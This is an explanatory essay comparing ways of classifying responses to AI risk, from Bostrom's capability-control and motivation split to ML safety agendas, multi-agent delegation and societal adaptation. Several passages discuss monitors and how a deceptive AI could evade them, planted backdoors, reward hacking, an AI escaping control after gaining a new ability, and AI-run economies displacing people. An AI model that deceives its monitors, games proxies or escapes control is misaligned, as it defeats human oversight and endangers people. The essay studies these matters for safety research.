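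These two roles are hard to keep apart in practice. A team of very fast uploads could acquire tremendous power and, according to the paper, would need to be extremely trustworthy, which brings back Bostrom's concern with motives. Competition might also change the upload population, since employers would tend to copy good workers who did not mind being copied or deleted, and such minds could come to dominate.

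Whether uploading could arrive before AGI is also uncertain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, compares trying to develop uploading first to enlarging a living bird until it can carry passengers, when working out aerodynamics and building a Boeing 747 would be easier. Sotala and Yampolskiy offer the opposing analogy that someone who knows no architecture may find it easier to copy a sturdy house than to design one.

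### Where oracles belong

The survey classes oracles as internal constraints. In Bostrom's chapter 9 they are the usual example of domesticity, which would also place them under motivation selection. Chapter 10 is less definite. According to *Superintelligence 15*, further notes from the LessWrong reading group, the chapter presents the oracle as one of several "castes" of AI. A genie carries out a command and waits for the next, a sovereign pursues long-range aims independently, and a tool need not be an agent at all. Developers can constrain an oracle through motivation selection, capability control or both.

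The term "oracle" describes a type of system, not what keeps the system in that role. One developer might build an AI that wants only to give correct answers, while another might take an AI with grand ambitions and connect it only to a printer. Both have an oracle, but only the first has changed the AI's motives. *Oracle* (2015), a wiki entry, notes that people often assume oracles are boxed and sometimes treat the study of oracles as the study of boxed ones, a usage that fits the survey's internal category poorly.

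Whichever label is right, Sotala and Yampolskiy give reasons to expect that oracles will not stay limited to answering questions. Owners would gain by letting them act directly, as traders already do with algorithms that buy and sell in fractions of a second. Even an oracle that only gives advice can end up making the decisions. They cite a warning that doctors might find it increasingly hard to disagree with APACHE, an expert system that advises them, if acting on its recommendations became routine. This danger comes from the habits of the people around the machine, so a taxonomy that covers only the machine's abilities and motives is likely to miss it.

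### How well the societal category holds together

The "societal" category includes treaties, brain uploading and doing nothing. These have little in common except that none is a way to design or confine an AGI, so the category holds whatever the design branches leave out. That is acceptable in a guide to the literature, but it would be of little use to a government, which would find a research ban and a plan for universal uploading under the same heading.

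Some proposals also belong partly to society and partly to design. "Legal machine language" would let governments write laws in a form that engineers could program into robots. Sotala and Yampolskiy class it as a motivational weakness and therefore as internal, although legislatures would write every rule in it. They also class the AGI Nanny, proposed by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, as internal. It would watch the world through powerful surveillance systems, control a large force of robots and prevent anyone from developing a more advanced AGI until it handed over power at a set time. Although the Nanny is a design, its role would be closer to that of a world government.

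The subgroups have similar problems. The survey lists the legal scholar John McGinnis under "regulate research", even though he thinks the government should fund safe AGI instead of trying to regulate AGI development.

Many of these difficulties disappear if an item can carry two labels. A law requiring every AGI to have an off switch combines a societal measure with a design feature. The law specifies who must act and how widely the requirement applies, and the switch limits the damage. A complete plan needs both parts, and the survey's great advantage over Bostrom's list is that it covers the first. The survey describes the proposals as "neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive" and suggests that the best approach will combine several.

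Later writers have sometimes overlooked the survey's limited claims. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* describes it as a full taxonomy of ways to align AI with human values. This overstates the survey's completeness and misdescribes its contents, which include proposals that do not align AI, such as a ban on powerful chips. When Sotala introduced the 2013 version on his website, in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, he claimed only that it should include every major kind of proposal, even if some examples were missing.

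Adding a societal category also does less than one might expect to cover malicious people. Sotala and Yampolskiy acknowledge that a group could use AGIs to develop weapons or seize political power, but they concentrate on AGIs that cause unexpected harm although their owners mean well. A law against misuse would fit easily in their societal branch, but they were not looking for one, so their survey has much of the same gap as Bostrom's control problem.

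### Strategy in Bostrom's book

Bostrom did consider societal responses. The survey credits him with one of its societal proposals, differential technological progress, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He proposed it in 2002, twelve years before *Superintelligence*.

The book deals with such matters after the control problem. Chapter 11 discusses wages and unemployment in a world with many competing superintelligences, and makes its own comparison between workers and horses. Chapter 14, on strategy, covers which technologies should come first, how a race might tempt developers to neglect safety, and how collaboration might help. It also discusses whether to promote research on copying human brains into computers. Bostrom thus treats that technology as a source of motives in chapter 9 and as a question of policy in chapter 14.

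Differential progress is easier to endorse than to apply. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that better communications networks might make AGIs more dangerous by giving them more machines to reach, or might be more resistant to attack. Work on AGI itself could be reckless while the philosophical problems remain unsolved, but it could also be prudent to start early, when primitive hardware would keep progress slow. Such questions depend on timing, so neither Bostrom's split nor the survey's three branches can settle them.

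### Extensions and replacements

Alexey Turchin began his *AGI safety solutions map* (2015) as a diagram of the survey, but he added three categories: using AI to create a safe AI, solutions with several levels, and a "meta-level" for the requirements that any theory of AI safety must meet. The first brings together proposals scattered across the survey, such as Armstrong's chain of AGIs and a plan to use tightly limited AGIs to help design more capable ones. The other two differ in kind, because a multi-level solution combines several responses and the meta-level requirements are tests for responses.

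Turchin uses a child's upbringing to illustrate layered protection. The child learns from example and from rules, comes to see why the rules matter, and knows that neighbours and police are watching. Turchin warns that combining weak methods does not simply add their chances of success, and that the layers have to protect against different things.

He also divides solutions into simple ones, which people already know how to carry out, such as "Do not create any AI", and complex ones, which need extensive research. Turchin thinks most simple solutions are weak, while complex ones could be much stronger but might not be ready in time. He hoped that systematic sorting would reveal empty cells for which someone could invent a solution. This division is useful for that because it crosses the others to form a grid. Unlike a tree, which has branches only where somebody has made a proposal, a grid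 can have empty cells. One could look, for instance, for an internal constraint that is simple enough to use today.

Turchin and Denkenberger later built a scheme around the survey's point about making only some AGIs safe. Their *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* separates local solutions, which make a particular AI safe, from global ones, which ensure that no AI on Earth is dangerous. They find far fewer global proposals.

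The 2017 book-chapter version of the original survey added newer references, including *Superintelligence*, but kept the same three categories.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) acknowledges the survey as an extensive predecessor but drops its categories, organising the technical work by the problem it addresses. One such problem is corrigibility, which means getting an AGI to cooperate when its designers try to fix a mistake they have made. Indifference to shutdown, which fitted awkwardly among the survey's internal constraints, clearly belongs here. Another approach to corrigibility is to make an AGI uncertain about its goals, so that it treats a person's attempt to switch it off as evidence that being off is better.

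Sorting by problem makes it easy to compare solutions to the same problem, but it tends to leave out proposals that do not start from a technical fault. The review has no heading for human enhancement or for doing nothing. Everitt and colleagues discuss public policy in a separate section after the technical ones, and most of the research agendas they compare do not cover it. They find only the agenda from the non-profit Future of Life Institute broad enough to include AGI's effects on society. In 2018 they wrote that public policy on AGI arguably did not exist, because governments seldom distinguished it from policy on AI in general. They refer readers to Sotala and Yampolskiy for more on the subject.

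## Why do machine-learning researchers sort by robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety?

Researchers in machine learning (ML) build programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, and they mostly want to know what to work on next. Bostrom's split and Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey do not help them much, because both sort proposals for controlling a machine that nobody has built. Researchers cannot test a box on a superintelligence, but they can already test whether an image classifier detects a picture unlike any in its training data. From 2015 onwards, several groups listed problems that researchers could study using existing systems.

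### Three earlier lists

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, with Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, published *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* in 2015. Its technical part divides the work by how a system can fail to do what people want. Verification deals with systems that do not meet their specification, validity with systems that meet it and still behave badly, security with deliberate manipulation by outsiders, and control with what people can do once a faulty system is running. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner is specified to collect as much dirt as possible. If a bug stops it halfway across the room, verification has failed. If it empties its bag on the carpet and collects the same dirt again, it meets the specification, but validity has failed. If a neighbour takes it over through the wireless network, security has failed, and if its owner cannot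 switch it off, control has failed.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four others, narrowed the subject to accidents, meaning unintended harm, and sorted them by where they originate. The designers may have chosen the wrong objective, so that a cleaning robot knocks over a vase (negative side effects) or hides the mess instead of removing it (reward hacking). They may have the right objective but find it impractical to check often (scalable oversight). Or the accident may arise during learning, when the robot tries something dangerous to see what happens (unsafe exploration) or meets conditions unlike those of its training (distributional shift). Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit this list with turning the philosophical worries of Bostrom and Yudkowsky into a technical research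 agenda.

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, divided the work into three engineering jobs in a 2018 blog post, *Building safe artificial intelligence*, by Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and the company's safety team. Specification means defining what the system is for, robustness means making it withstand disturbances, and assurance means watching and controlling it while it runs. King Midas's wish that everything he touched should turn to gold is an example of a specification problem. Assurance includes inspection, such as working out why a system made a decision, and enforcement, such as an off-switch that the system doesn't resist. The scheme therefore has a place for something like Bostrom's capability control.

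### The 2021 agenda

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt revised the 2016 list with five years of hindsight. Schulman and Steinhardt had also worked on the earlier list. The paper defines ML safety as "ML research aimed at making the adoption of ML more beneficial", with an emphasis on long-term risks and long-tail risks, meaning those from rare events with very large effects. It concentrates on problems that should get worse as capability grows, or that seem likely to become harder during the decade.

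This definition excludes treaties, however useful, because they are not ML research. It also excludes clumsy grammar in a translation program, because better models will probably fix it without safety research.

The case for starting early rests partly on older kinds of engineering. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a report for the US Department of Defense which found that about 75% of the most critical decisions about a system's safety come early in its development. The internet's designers gave little thought to security, and decades of patches have not made up for it. Flaws in solutions also take time to find. Years passed before anyone found the mistake in Alfred Kempe's nineteenth-century proof of the four-colour theorem.

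These researchers also don't expect competition or regulation to make AI safe. Boeing took shortcuts on the 737 MAX to keep up with a rival, and two crashes within five months killed 346 people. Strict safety rules have usually followed a catastrophe, which is too late if the catastrophe is large enough. The researchers hope to have solutions ready, so that regulators can demand more and companies can comply more cheaply.

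The agenda groups twelve problems into four areas by what the research does about a hazard, meaning a source of danger.

| Area | What the research does | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Helps systems withstand hazards | Rare extreme events; attackers |
| Monitoring | Helps people identify hazards | Anomalies; outputs that misrepresent the model; hidden functions |
| Alignment | Steers the system itself | Learning values; acting on them; gaming of proxies; clarifying values; unintended consequences |
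| Systemic safety | Reduces hazards in the system's surroundings | Cyberattacks; poor decisions by institutions |

### Robustness

Robustness research tries to make systems withstand unusual events such as the Flash Crash of 2010. Automated trading systems overreacted to odd market movements and set off a feedback loop that wiped out a trillion dollars of share value within minutes. A self-driving car can mishandle even a stop sign, which may be tilted, half hidden or printed on a shirt. A driver should also disregard a stop sign that a traffic officer is holding upside down.

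One research direction is to test systems on extreme events, including simulated events and those that people would find hard. Another is to study "competent errors", in which a system skilfully carries out the wrong task. For example, a digital assistant might correctly use a credit card to book a flight, but to the wrong destination.

The other half of robustness is resisting attackers. Much of the existing work assumed an attacker who could change an image only slightly, which simplifies the mathematics, but real attackers have no reason to accept that limit. Someone trying to get malware past a detector doesn't care whether it closely resembles a harmless program, and someone evading a copyright filter can rotate the picture. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend research on attacks whose form the defender does not know in advance. They also suggest comparing the views from a self-driving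 car's several cameras, because an altered view that fools one camera may be inconsistent with the others.

### Monitoring

An anomaly detector warns operators when something unusual happens and can switch the system to a safe fallback. It may also catch new kinds of misuse, which malicious users have reason to invent because defenders already know the familiar ones. A useful detector must raise few false alarms, since operators who hear too many stop paying attention.

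Hendrycks and colleagues also put calibration and honesty under monitoring, because both help the person watching a model decide when to trust it and when to override it. A forecasting model is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the occasions when it predicts a 70% chance of rain. An honest model asserts only what it believes. In 2021 language models often gave fluent explanations of their answers that were entirely made up, and gave different ones when asked again. One proposed remedy is to build tests that detect when a model contradicts itself, because a model that affirms and denies the same claim cannot believe everything it asserts.

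The remaining problem is hidden functions. Some are backdoors, which an attacker plants during training. A face-recognition lock might work properly for everyone except a person wearing a particular piece of jewellery, whom it always lets in. Others appear without anyone planting them. GPT-3, a 2020 language model, became able to do arithmetic as its makers enlarged it, although they had not explicitly taught it any. The agenda proposes scanning models for dangerous abilities, and planting hidden functions on purpose to test the scanners.

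This scheme also counts removing a dangerous ability as monitoring. Once researchers have found one, such as deception, they should train the model to forget it or change the training so that later models never acquire it. Bostrom would have called this stunting. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that it may be hard to tell whether an ability is gone or only harder to detect.

### Alignment

Alignment usually means making an AI pursue what its designers or users intend. In the 2021 agenda it means building models that "represent and safely optimize hard-to-specify human values". The difference matters when the designers' intentions are harmful. Hendrycks and colleagues point to companies that have destroyed rainforests or told customers that cigarettes were healthy, and they doubt that the pursuit of wealth will keep serving what people care about under extreme automation. They discuss this societal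 problem briefly before turning to the technical ones.

A system that recommends videos will tend to pursue clicks and viewing time because they are easy to measure and wellbeing is not. Value-learning researchers look for better measures, but a model that understands human values may still not act on them. The paper gives the example of sociopaths, who can be intelligent and morally aware without being inclined to behave morally. Like Bostrom, it treats getting from understanding to obedience as a separate problem, whereas Ernest Davis thought that step would be easy.

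A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what people want, and a capable system may game it by scoring well without delivering what they want. In one boat-racing game, an AI earned a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats instead of finishing the race. The agenda's main remedies for proxy gaming come from other areas. If a neural network does the scoring, the AI being scored is in effect attacking it, so the scorer must be robust. Monitoring can help catch an AI that wins approval by deceiving people.

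Two further directions closely resemble Bostrom's methods. Value clarification, much like indirect normativity, would use AI to help work out which values people would endorse after careful deliberation. Researchers could start by trying to build a system that does well in the philosophy olympiad. Work on unintended consequences includes designing agents that prefer reversible actions and avoid disturbing things whose value they don't know, which resembles domesticity.

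### Systemic safety

Systemic safety means using ML to make an AI system's surroundings less dangerous. It does not mean laws and treaties, as Sotala and Yampolskiy's societal proposals might suggest. An AI with excellent values is still unsafe if a thief can break into the computer it runs on, so one research direction is to train models that detect intruders and find and repair software weaknesses.

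The other direction is to help institutions make better decisions. Nuclear weapons are a reliable technology, yet misunderstanding and political turmoil during the Cold War brought several close calls. ML systems might forecast political events or epidemics by drawing together more information than a person can. In a crisis, they might also remind leaders of past cases and overlooked options. Leaders could trust a forecast too much or take bigger risks because of it, and Hendrycks and colleagues urge caution about both.

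"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" describes policy and governance as integral to safe deployment, but leaves them out because its expected readers are mostly technical researchers. A single project can therefore fall partly inside systemic safety and partly outside it. A law requiring companies to submit to audits would fall outside, while research on the software that auditors use could fall inside.

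### An agenda and not a catalogue

Hendrycks and colleagues call their four problems "ready for research" and say the list is not exhaustive. In an appendix, they rate each of the twelve narrower problems for importance, neglect and likely progress. Using ML for cybersecurity gets the top mark for both neglect and likely progress. Robustness against attackers gets the bottom mark for neglect, because it was already among the ten most popular topics at leading conferences. They rate value clarification as highly neglected but expect little early progress on it.

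Ratings like these are useful for choosing a thesis topic, but they would be a poor guide to choosing safeguards, because a safeguard such as an off-switch does not become less useful when many people have studied it.

The paper has no section on containment, and it uses the phrase "box in" only for attackers whose doctored images might fool one of a car's cameras. Some of its proposals could still help contain an AI. The fallback triggered by an anomaly detector works like one of Bostrom's tripwires, and software that detects unauthorized data transfers could monitor an AI as easily as an intruder. The paper also says that models unsuitable for wide distribution will need secure computers, but it presents this as a way to protect the models from attackers, not to protect people from the models.

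The paper gives a little more space to limits on an AI's abilities. It discusses removing dangerous capabilities and suggests that researchers teach systems to obey constraints, but it has no general programme for keeping an AI weak or giving it few permissions.

The omission is reasonable in a research agenda, because disconnecting a computer from the internet requires no new machine learning. But it would be a serious gap in a checklist of precautions, because a company could fund excellent work in all four areas and still give an untrustworthy model the password to its servers.

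### The hazard formula

The four areas might look like a list of whatever was interesting in 2021. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, gave them a firmer basis by connecting them to a formula from general risk analysis:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Hazard here means how severe and how common a source of danger is. Exposure is how much people, property or systems come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them. The owners of a chemical plant can lower the hazard by using safer chemicals, the exposure by building far from a town and the vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing. A student's notes, *summary of ml safety course*, apply the formula to influenza. The hazard is how common and severe the virus is, the exposure is contact with possible carriers, and old age or poor health increases vulnerability.

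Alignment lowers the hazard, monitoring lowers exposure and robustness lowers vulnerability. Systemic safety can lower all three. Hendrycks and Mazeika say the multiplication sign only indicates that the factors interact, so the formula can't be relied on for precise predictions, though invented numbers can still show how it works.

Suppose an AI that plans the flow of electricity across a country issues 200 dangerous instructions a year by mistake. Monitors stop half of them. The rest reach a second AI, which runs the substations and fails to cope with one in ten, and each failure causes a blackout. The country has 200 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 10 blackouts a year.

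| Improvement | Hazard | Exposure | Vulnerability | Blackouts a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Alignment halves the dangerous instructions | 100 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Monitors stop 90% of them | 200 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 |
| The second AI copes with 98% of those it receives | 200 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 2 |
| All three | 100 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.2 |

No single improvement cuts blackouts by more than a factor of five, but together they cut them by a factor of fifty, to one every five years. This is the appeal of defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that one can hold when another fails. The 2021 paper illustrates this with a picture of slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes seldom line up.

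The calculation assumes that the planning AI causes blackouts only by mistake. If it is instead trying to cause them and has learned which instructions the monitors miss, exposure rises from 0.1 to 1 even with all three improvements in place, and blackouts rise from 0.2 a year to 2. If it also picks the instructions that the substations handle worst, so that half of them cause blackouts, the country has 50 blackouts a year, five times as many as it had from mistakes with none of the improvements. Hendrycks and Mazeika call a hazard with intent to exploit a vulnerability a "threat", but the formula has no separate term for intent.

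The areas also match the factors only loosely. In the chemical plant, the workers are the ones who are vulnerable. Robustness research deals with the vulnerability of AI systems, so the substation example had to include a second AI for robustness to protect. Making the planning AI more robust would not make the substations any less vulnerable.

Similarly, monitoring is only one way to reduce exposure. Building a chemical plant far from a town also reduces it, and so does confining an AI. Containment therefore fits naturally into the formula, though not into the four areas.

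### When recovery is impossible

Hendrycks and Mazeika also give a longer version of the formula, which also divides by people's ability to cope. People might have no ability to cope after losing control of a powerful AI, which would make the risk infinite. This conveys why an existential catastrophe differs from an ordinary accident, but it is useless for comparing dangers, because a one-in-ten chance of extinction and a one-in-a-billion chance would both come out as infinite.

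Their measure of reliability is more helpful here. If a system succeeds with probability p, it has k "nines" of reliability, where k = −log₁₀(1 − p). A system that works 99% of the time has two nines, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. Each extra nine makes failure ten times less likely. If we assume for simplicity that catastrophes happen at random at a steady rate, it also makes the expected wait for one ten times longer. For a failure that would end civilisation, the gain of 0.9 percentage points from 99% to 99.9% would therefore multiply civilisation's expected lifespan by ten.

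In his 2025 textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, Hendrycks uses the same reasoning to question talk of "solving" alignment. He argues that no complex system reaches zero risk and that searching for a perfect solution may distract people from useful partial ones. He suggests aiming for negligible catastrophic risk, such as a chance of existential catastrophe below 0.01% per century.

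### What the four areas add to the classic split, and what they lose

Bostrom's split between capability and motive fits largely inside the hazard term. In the textbook, Hendrycks divides that term into the probability and the severity of an accident. He says that judging the risk of an AI seizing critical infrastructure requires knowing both whether it is able to and how likely it is to try. His advice on proxy gaming also puts capability and motive under hazard, which developers can lower either by giving an AI the right goal or by limiting its power.

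The 2021 scheme is broader than Bostrom's because it doesn't assume that the danger comes from an AI that might turn on its makers. A self-driving car that misreads a stop sign has no bad motive, and limiting its abilities would only make it drive worse. An AI may also behave well until a criminal hijacks it. Bostrom's eight methods offer little for either case, while robustness covers both. The 2021 scheme also expands detection from one of Bostrom's methods, the tripwire, into a whole area with its own research problems.

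Hendrycks and Mazeika give another reason not to sort everything by its direct effect on a dangerous machine. Complex systems often fail through many causes that reinforce one another, such as tired operators, a rushed schedule and a neglected inspection. Older methods of accident analysis instead look for a root cause and a chain of events leading from it to the disaster. Research that makes a safety feature cheaper might prevent more accidents than research on one particular fault, because more designers would include the feature.

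Most of Bostrom's methods fit into the four areas. Direct specification, indirect normativity and domesticity go under alignment. Tripwires go under monitoring, as does stunting when it means removing a skill. Boxing has no area of its own. Augmentation is missing because it starts from a human mind, and the agenda has no proposal to pay an AI for cooperating.

The scheme obscures which safeguards depend on the AI's goodwill. Two companies could each report strong monitoring when one relies on its model to describe its plans honestly and the other inspects the model's internal workings for signs of dangerous plans. Once the model has a reason to lie, the first company's safeguard fails, while the second's might still work if the inspection is good enough. The scheme counts both as monitoring, but Carlsmith's distinction between motives and options would separate them.

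Hendrycks and colleagues recognize that a system may evade its monitors, and they do not assume that honest outputs alone are enough. They cite simple digital organisms that evolved to "play dead" when they detected that they were being observed, and cars that Volkswagen designed to evade emissions tests. But this warning appears in their discussion of hidden functions rather than in the classification, so anyone who adopts only the four headings will miss the warning.

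The headings also don't show whether research makes the world safer overall. Hendrycks gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers developed it to make AI safer, and it falls under alignment, but it also made models better at many tasks and so may have brought new dangers sooner. He wants researchers to measure effects on both safety and general ability. Later tests of safety benchmarks address this problem.

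### How the scheme has changed since 2021

The textbook keeps monitoring, robustness, alignment and systemic safety as sections of its chapter on individual AI systems, but Hendrycks has moved much of their contents. Proxy gaming, formerly an alignment problem, is now under robustness. The alignment section covers deception prominently, along with techniques for controlling whether a model lies and for removing dangerous knowledge. The topics that seemed most oddly placed under monitoring in 2021 are therefore now mostly in more conventional places.

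Removing knowledge from models is now a research field called machine unlearning. One use is to remove some virology knowledge so that a model is less helpful to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. Unlike a filter on questions and answers, this doesn't require the developer to catch every malicious request. Hendrycks leaves open how useful the method is, because a model might relearn the material from a small amount of new training data. Researchers also have to find out which knowledge they can remove without harming the model's legitimate uses.

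Systemic safety has spread beyond its original definition. It now includes using AI to spot epidemics early, screen orders for synthetic genes and check facts online. Hendrycks adds measures that involve no AI, such as better ventilation in buildings, germicidal lamps and stocks of masks. Elsewhere in the book he includes reducing inequality and improving mental health, on the grounds that fewer people might then want to use AI to cause harm. This brings the category close to Sotala and Yampolskiy's societal branch, although the book still covers law and international agreements in a separate chapter on governance.

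The book does not use the four areas consistently, either. Its chapter on safety engineering covers robustness, monitoring and "control", which replaces alignment. A closing table of research topics uses eight narrower headings, including transparency, unlearning and machine ethics, and keeps only "systemic safety" of the four original names. Hendrycks and Mazeika had already offered an alternative grouping for much of the field in 2022, into AI security, transparency and machine ethics, so these changes are less of a retreat than they seem.

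Other researchers have gone back to the five problems of 2016. In 2025, Roytburg and Miller searched the proceedings of twelve conferences for safety and ethics papers, and they built their safety search terms from surveys that cover those five problems. They also searched for "AI containment", "oracle AI" and "shutdown problem", which come from Bostrom's branch of the field and have no heading in the 2021 agenda.

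Their sketch of the field traces work on alignment, interpretability and control to the 2016 list. They use "control" to mean constraining harmful behaviour, while Hendrycks uses it mainly for shaping what a model is inclined to do. The word can therefore refer to either half of Bostrom's split.

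## What appears when a scheme looks beyond one AI and one developer?

Bostrom's two categories describe ways to control one AI, and most of the 2021 machine-learning agenda describes ways to improve one. But several AI systems can cause a disaster together while each does what its owner asks, and a criminal can use a perfectly obedient AI to cause one. Some researchers have therefore sorted responses by how many people and AI systems take part, or by the point in a disaster at which each response acts. Others have sorted them by the kind of work each response requires of an organisation.

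### One or many people, one or many AIs

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) describes handing a task to an AI system as delegation. One or many people may delegate to one or many systems, which gives four combinations. An institution counts as one person if it acts with enough unity to resemble one. AI programs count as separate systems if much more information flows within each of them than between them.

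The simplest combination is one person and one AI, such as a manager whose AI runs a warehouse. The task is to make the AI serve her goals. Bostrom's eight methods address roughly this situation.

A company that runs a fleet of delivery robots is one party delegating to many systems. Each robot may have a safe way to shut down, but shutting them all down together may be dangerous. Critch and Krueger compare this to a hospital, where one doctor can safely take a sick day but not all the doctors can at the same time. A partial shutdown can also be dangerous, for example if air traffic controllers stop work while pilots keep taking off.

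Sometimes many people delegate to one AI. For example, a committee from several countries might oversee a system that distributes electricity. The committee must decide whether any one member can order a shutdown or everyone has to agree. A member who distrusts the AI might hesitate to propose a shutdown, for fear that the AI will find out and make itself harder to stop. Critch and Krueger therefore suggest research on keeping such discussions private from the AI, as well as research on AIs that predict how a committee would settle details it left out of its instructions. They acknowledge that these two aims conflict.

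In a stock market where rival investors use automated traders, many people delegate to many AIs. The Flash Crash of 2010 arose from competing investors using such programs. Making one investor's program more faithful to its owner would not necessarily prevent another crash.

Critch and Krueger pair each of the four combinations with three abilities that people need. Comprehension is understanding how an AI works and what it will do. Instruction is conveying to the AI what it should do. Control is keeping or regaining command of the situation when comprehension and instruction fail, for instance by switching the AI off.

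Critch and Krueger sort 29 research directions into the resulting grid of twelve cells. Turchin hoped that a grid would reveal missing solutions, and in this one the cell for controlling many AIs on behalf of one person has no research directions. That cell includes the problem of shutting down a fleet of AIs safely, and Critch and Krueger leave it to their readers to find directions for it.

### How obedient AIs can cause a disaster

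If researchers learned only how to make one powerful AI serve one person, many people would still soon be using many powerful AIs. Critch and Krueger call this the multiplicity thesis. Outsiders would want a share of control over the first system, and its makers might disagree about how to use it. The makers would also have a financial reason to sell copies, and rivals would have a reason to build their own.

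Here is an invented example of how that could go wrong. Suppose ten factories each have an AI that faithfully advises the owner on how to make money. Expanding production earns a factory 5 but causes pollution that costs each of the ten factories 1. Whatever the others do, a factory gains 5 − 1 = 4 by expanding, so every AI correctly advises its owner to expand. But when all ten expand, each ends up with 5 − 10 = −5.

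No AI in this example has misunderstood its owner or wants to hurt anyone. A pollution tax or an agreement among the owners would solve the problem. An AI that cared equally about all ten factories would also give different advice, but it would be overruling its owner's interests. Motivation selection could therefore help, but only after somebody had decided whose interests the AI should serve. Critch and Krueger prefer the word "delegation" to "alignment" partly because it is unclear what it would mean to align an AI with several people who disagree.

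One scenario involving many AIs and developers could end in human extinction. Companies run entirely by AIs might outcompete human ones and trade mainly with each other, until they could sustain an economy without people. Humanity would then have nothing to bargain with, and the companies' waste or use of resources could make the Earth uninhabitable. No single developer would be responsible for that economy, so there might be no coordinated effort to make it safe.

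Separate developers can also create a danger that none of them would have found by testing its own product. In one of Critch and Krueger's scenarios, a group deploys a powerful AI that lacks some key ability. Another group then publishes an algorithm that supplies the ability, and the AI finds and uses it. The first group had tested a system too weak to escape human control, and the second had published only an algorithm.

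How worrying this is depends on whether people could coordinate after powerful AIs had spread. Critch and Krueger give examples on both sides. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which bans CFCs, only 14 years after scientists discovered that these gases damage the ozone layer. In the First World War, commanders had not worked out how to fight with the machine guns and mustard gas they already had, and casualties reached unprecedented levels. Critch and Krueger make no prediction, but they think it wise to prepare technical solutions in advance. The ozone case is only somewhat reassuring, because AI could cause harm much faster than countries responded to CFCs. Automated traders caused the Flash Crash in minutes.

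### Is one AI still the right place to start?

A defender of Bostrom's split can reply that researchers must solve the problem of a single AI in any case. Critch and Krueger largely agree, saying that aligning one AI with one person may be the "first and simplest prerequisite" for bringing highly intelligent AI safely into society, and that more complicated arrangements are very unlikely to work without it. If the owners of the ten factories could not get their AIs to follow instructions, an agreement to limit pollution would achieve little.

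This is a good reason to keep a scheme for single systems and to do much of the research on them first, but not to deploy the results as soon as they are ready. Critch and Krueger distinguish the benefits of research from the benefits of deployment. A breakthrough with one AI should help researchers who study many, but if companies release products based on it before that later research is done, the products may interact in ways nobody has studied. The breakthrough could also make competing developers more willing to rush.

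The reply also does nothing about malicious users, because an AI that serves its user more faithfully is more useful to them too. Critch and Krueger consider people who deliberately deploy a dangerous AI, but their research directions do not explicitly address weapons that AI might help people develop.

Critch and Krueger's grid also blurs the distinction between an AI that cannot do harm and one that does not want to. The control row combines methods for shutting an AI down with research on shaping an AI's motives so that it defers to people. They deliberately avoid treating AI systems as agents with points of view, so that their arguments also cover tools and markets of interacting programs. Anyone using the grid to choose safeguards would still have to find out which ones depend on the AI's cooperation.

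Even reliable cooperation can be dangerous when many people depend on the AI. If an AI running a city's electricity grid always deferred to one person, that person's mistaken shutdown order could leave the city without power.

### Sorting responses by when they act

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses a scheme based on timing, which divides the path to harm into five steps: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads to users (diffusion), someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and that harm has a wider impact.

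Measures that affect the first two steps are "capability-modifying". Adaptation takes as given which capabilities exist and who has them, and changes other parts of society so that less harm results. Bernardi and colleagues divide it into three kinds:

- Avoidance makes dangerous use less likely, by making it harder or more costly.
- Defence makes it less likely that dangerous use causes the initial harm, or makes that harm smaller.
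- Remedy reduces the impact once the initial harm has happened.

They compare adaptation to adjusting society to a changing climate, as opposed to cutting carbon emissions.

The case for adaptation is that controlling who has a capability becomes harder as the capability gets cheaper. The computing needed to train GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Limits on capability can also block good uses, since a model with less information about virology is less useful to medical students as well as to terrorists.

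*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) sorts defences against any cause of extinction, including asteroids and pandemics, by when they act. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to happen, response makes it less likely to grow into a severe global catastrophe, and resilience makes a global catastrophe less likely to kill everyone or prevent a lasting recovery.

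The table follows an AI-assisted attack on a power grid. The layers in the last column treat the blackout as the catastrophe.

| What happens | Possible response | Bernardi and colleagues | Cotton-Barratt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer builds an AI that can find software flaws | Train it to refuse harmful requests | Development | Prevention |
| The AI becomes available to terrorists | Release it in stages and close abusers' accounts | Diffusion | Prevention |
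| Terrorists use it to plan an attack | Cooperate internationally to trace and prosecute them | Avoidance | Prevention |
| The attack reaches the grid's computers | Use AI to find and repair the flaws first | Defence | Prevention |
| Hospitals and water pumps lose power | Provide backup power and rehearse restarting the grid | Remedy | Response |
| Disorder spreads and societies collapse worldwide | Maintain refuges with stored food | Remedy | Resilience |

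The later rows include measures that Bostrom's list omits, such as hospital generators. A generator works whether the attackers used an AI, a stolen password or explosives, and nobody has to understand an AI's motives to install one. Preparations can still fail in simple ways. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn, for example, against storing the plans for a power cut on computers.

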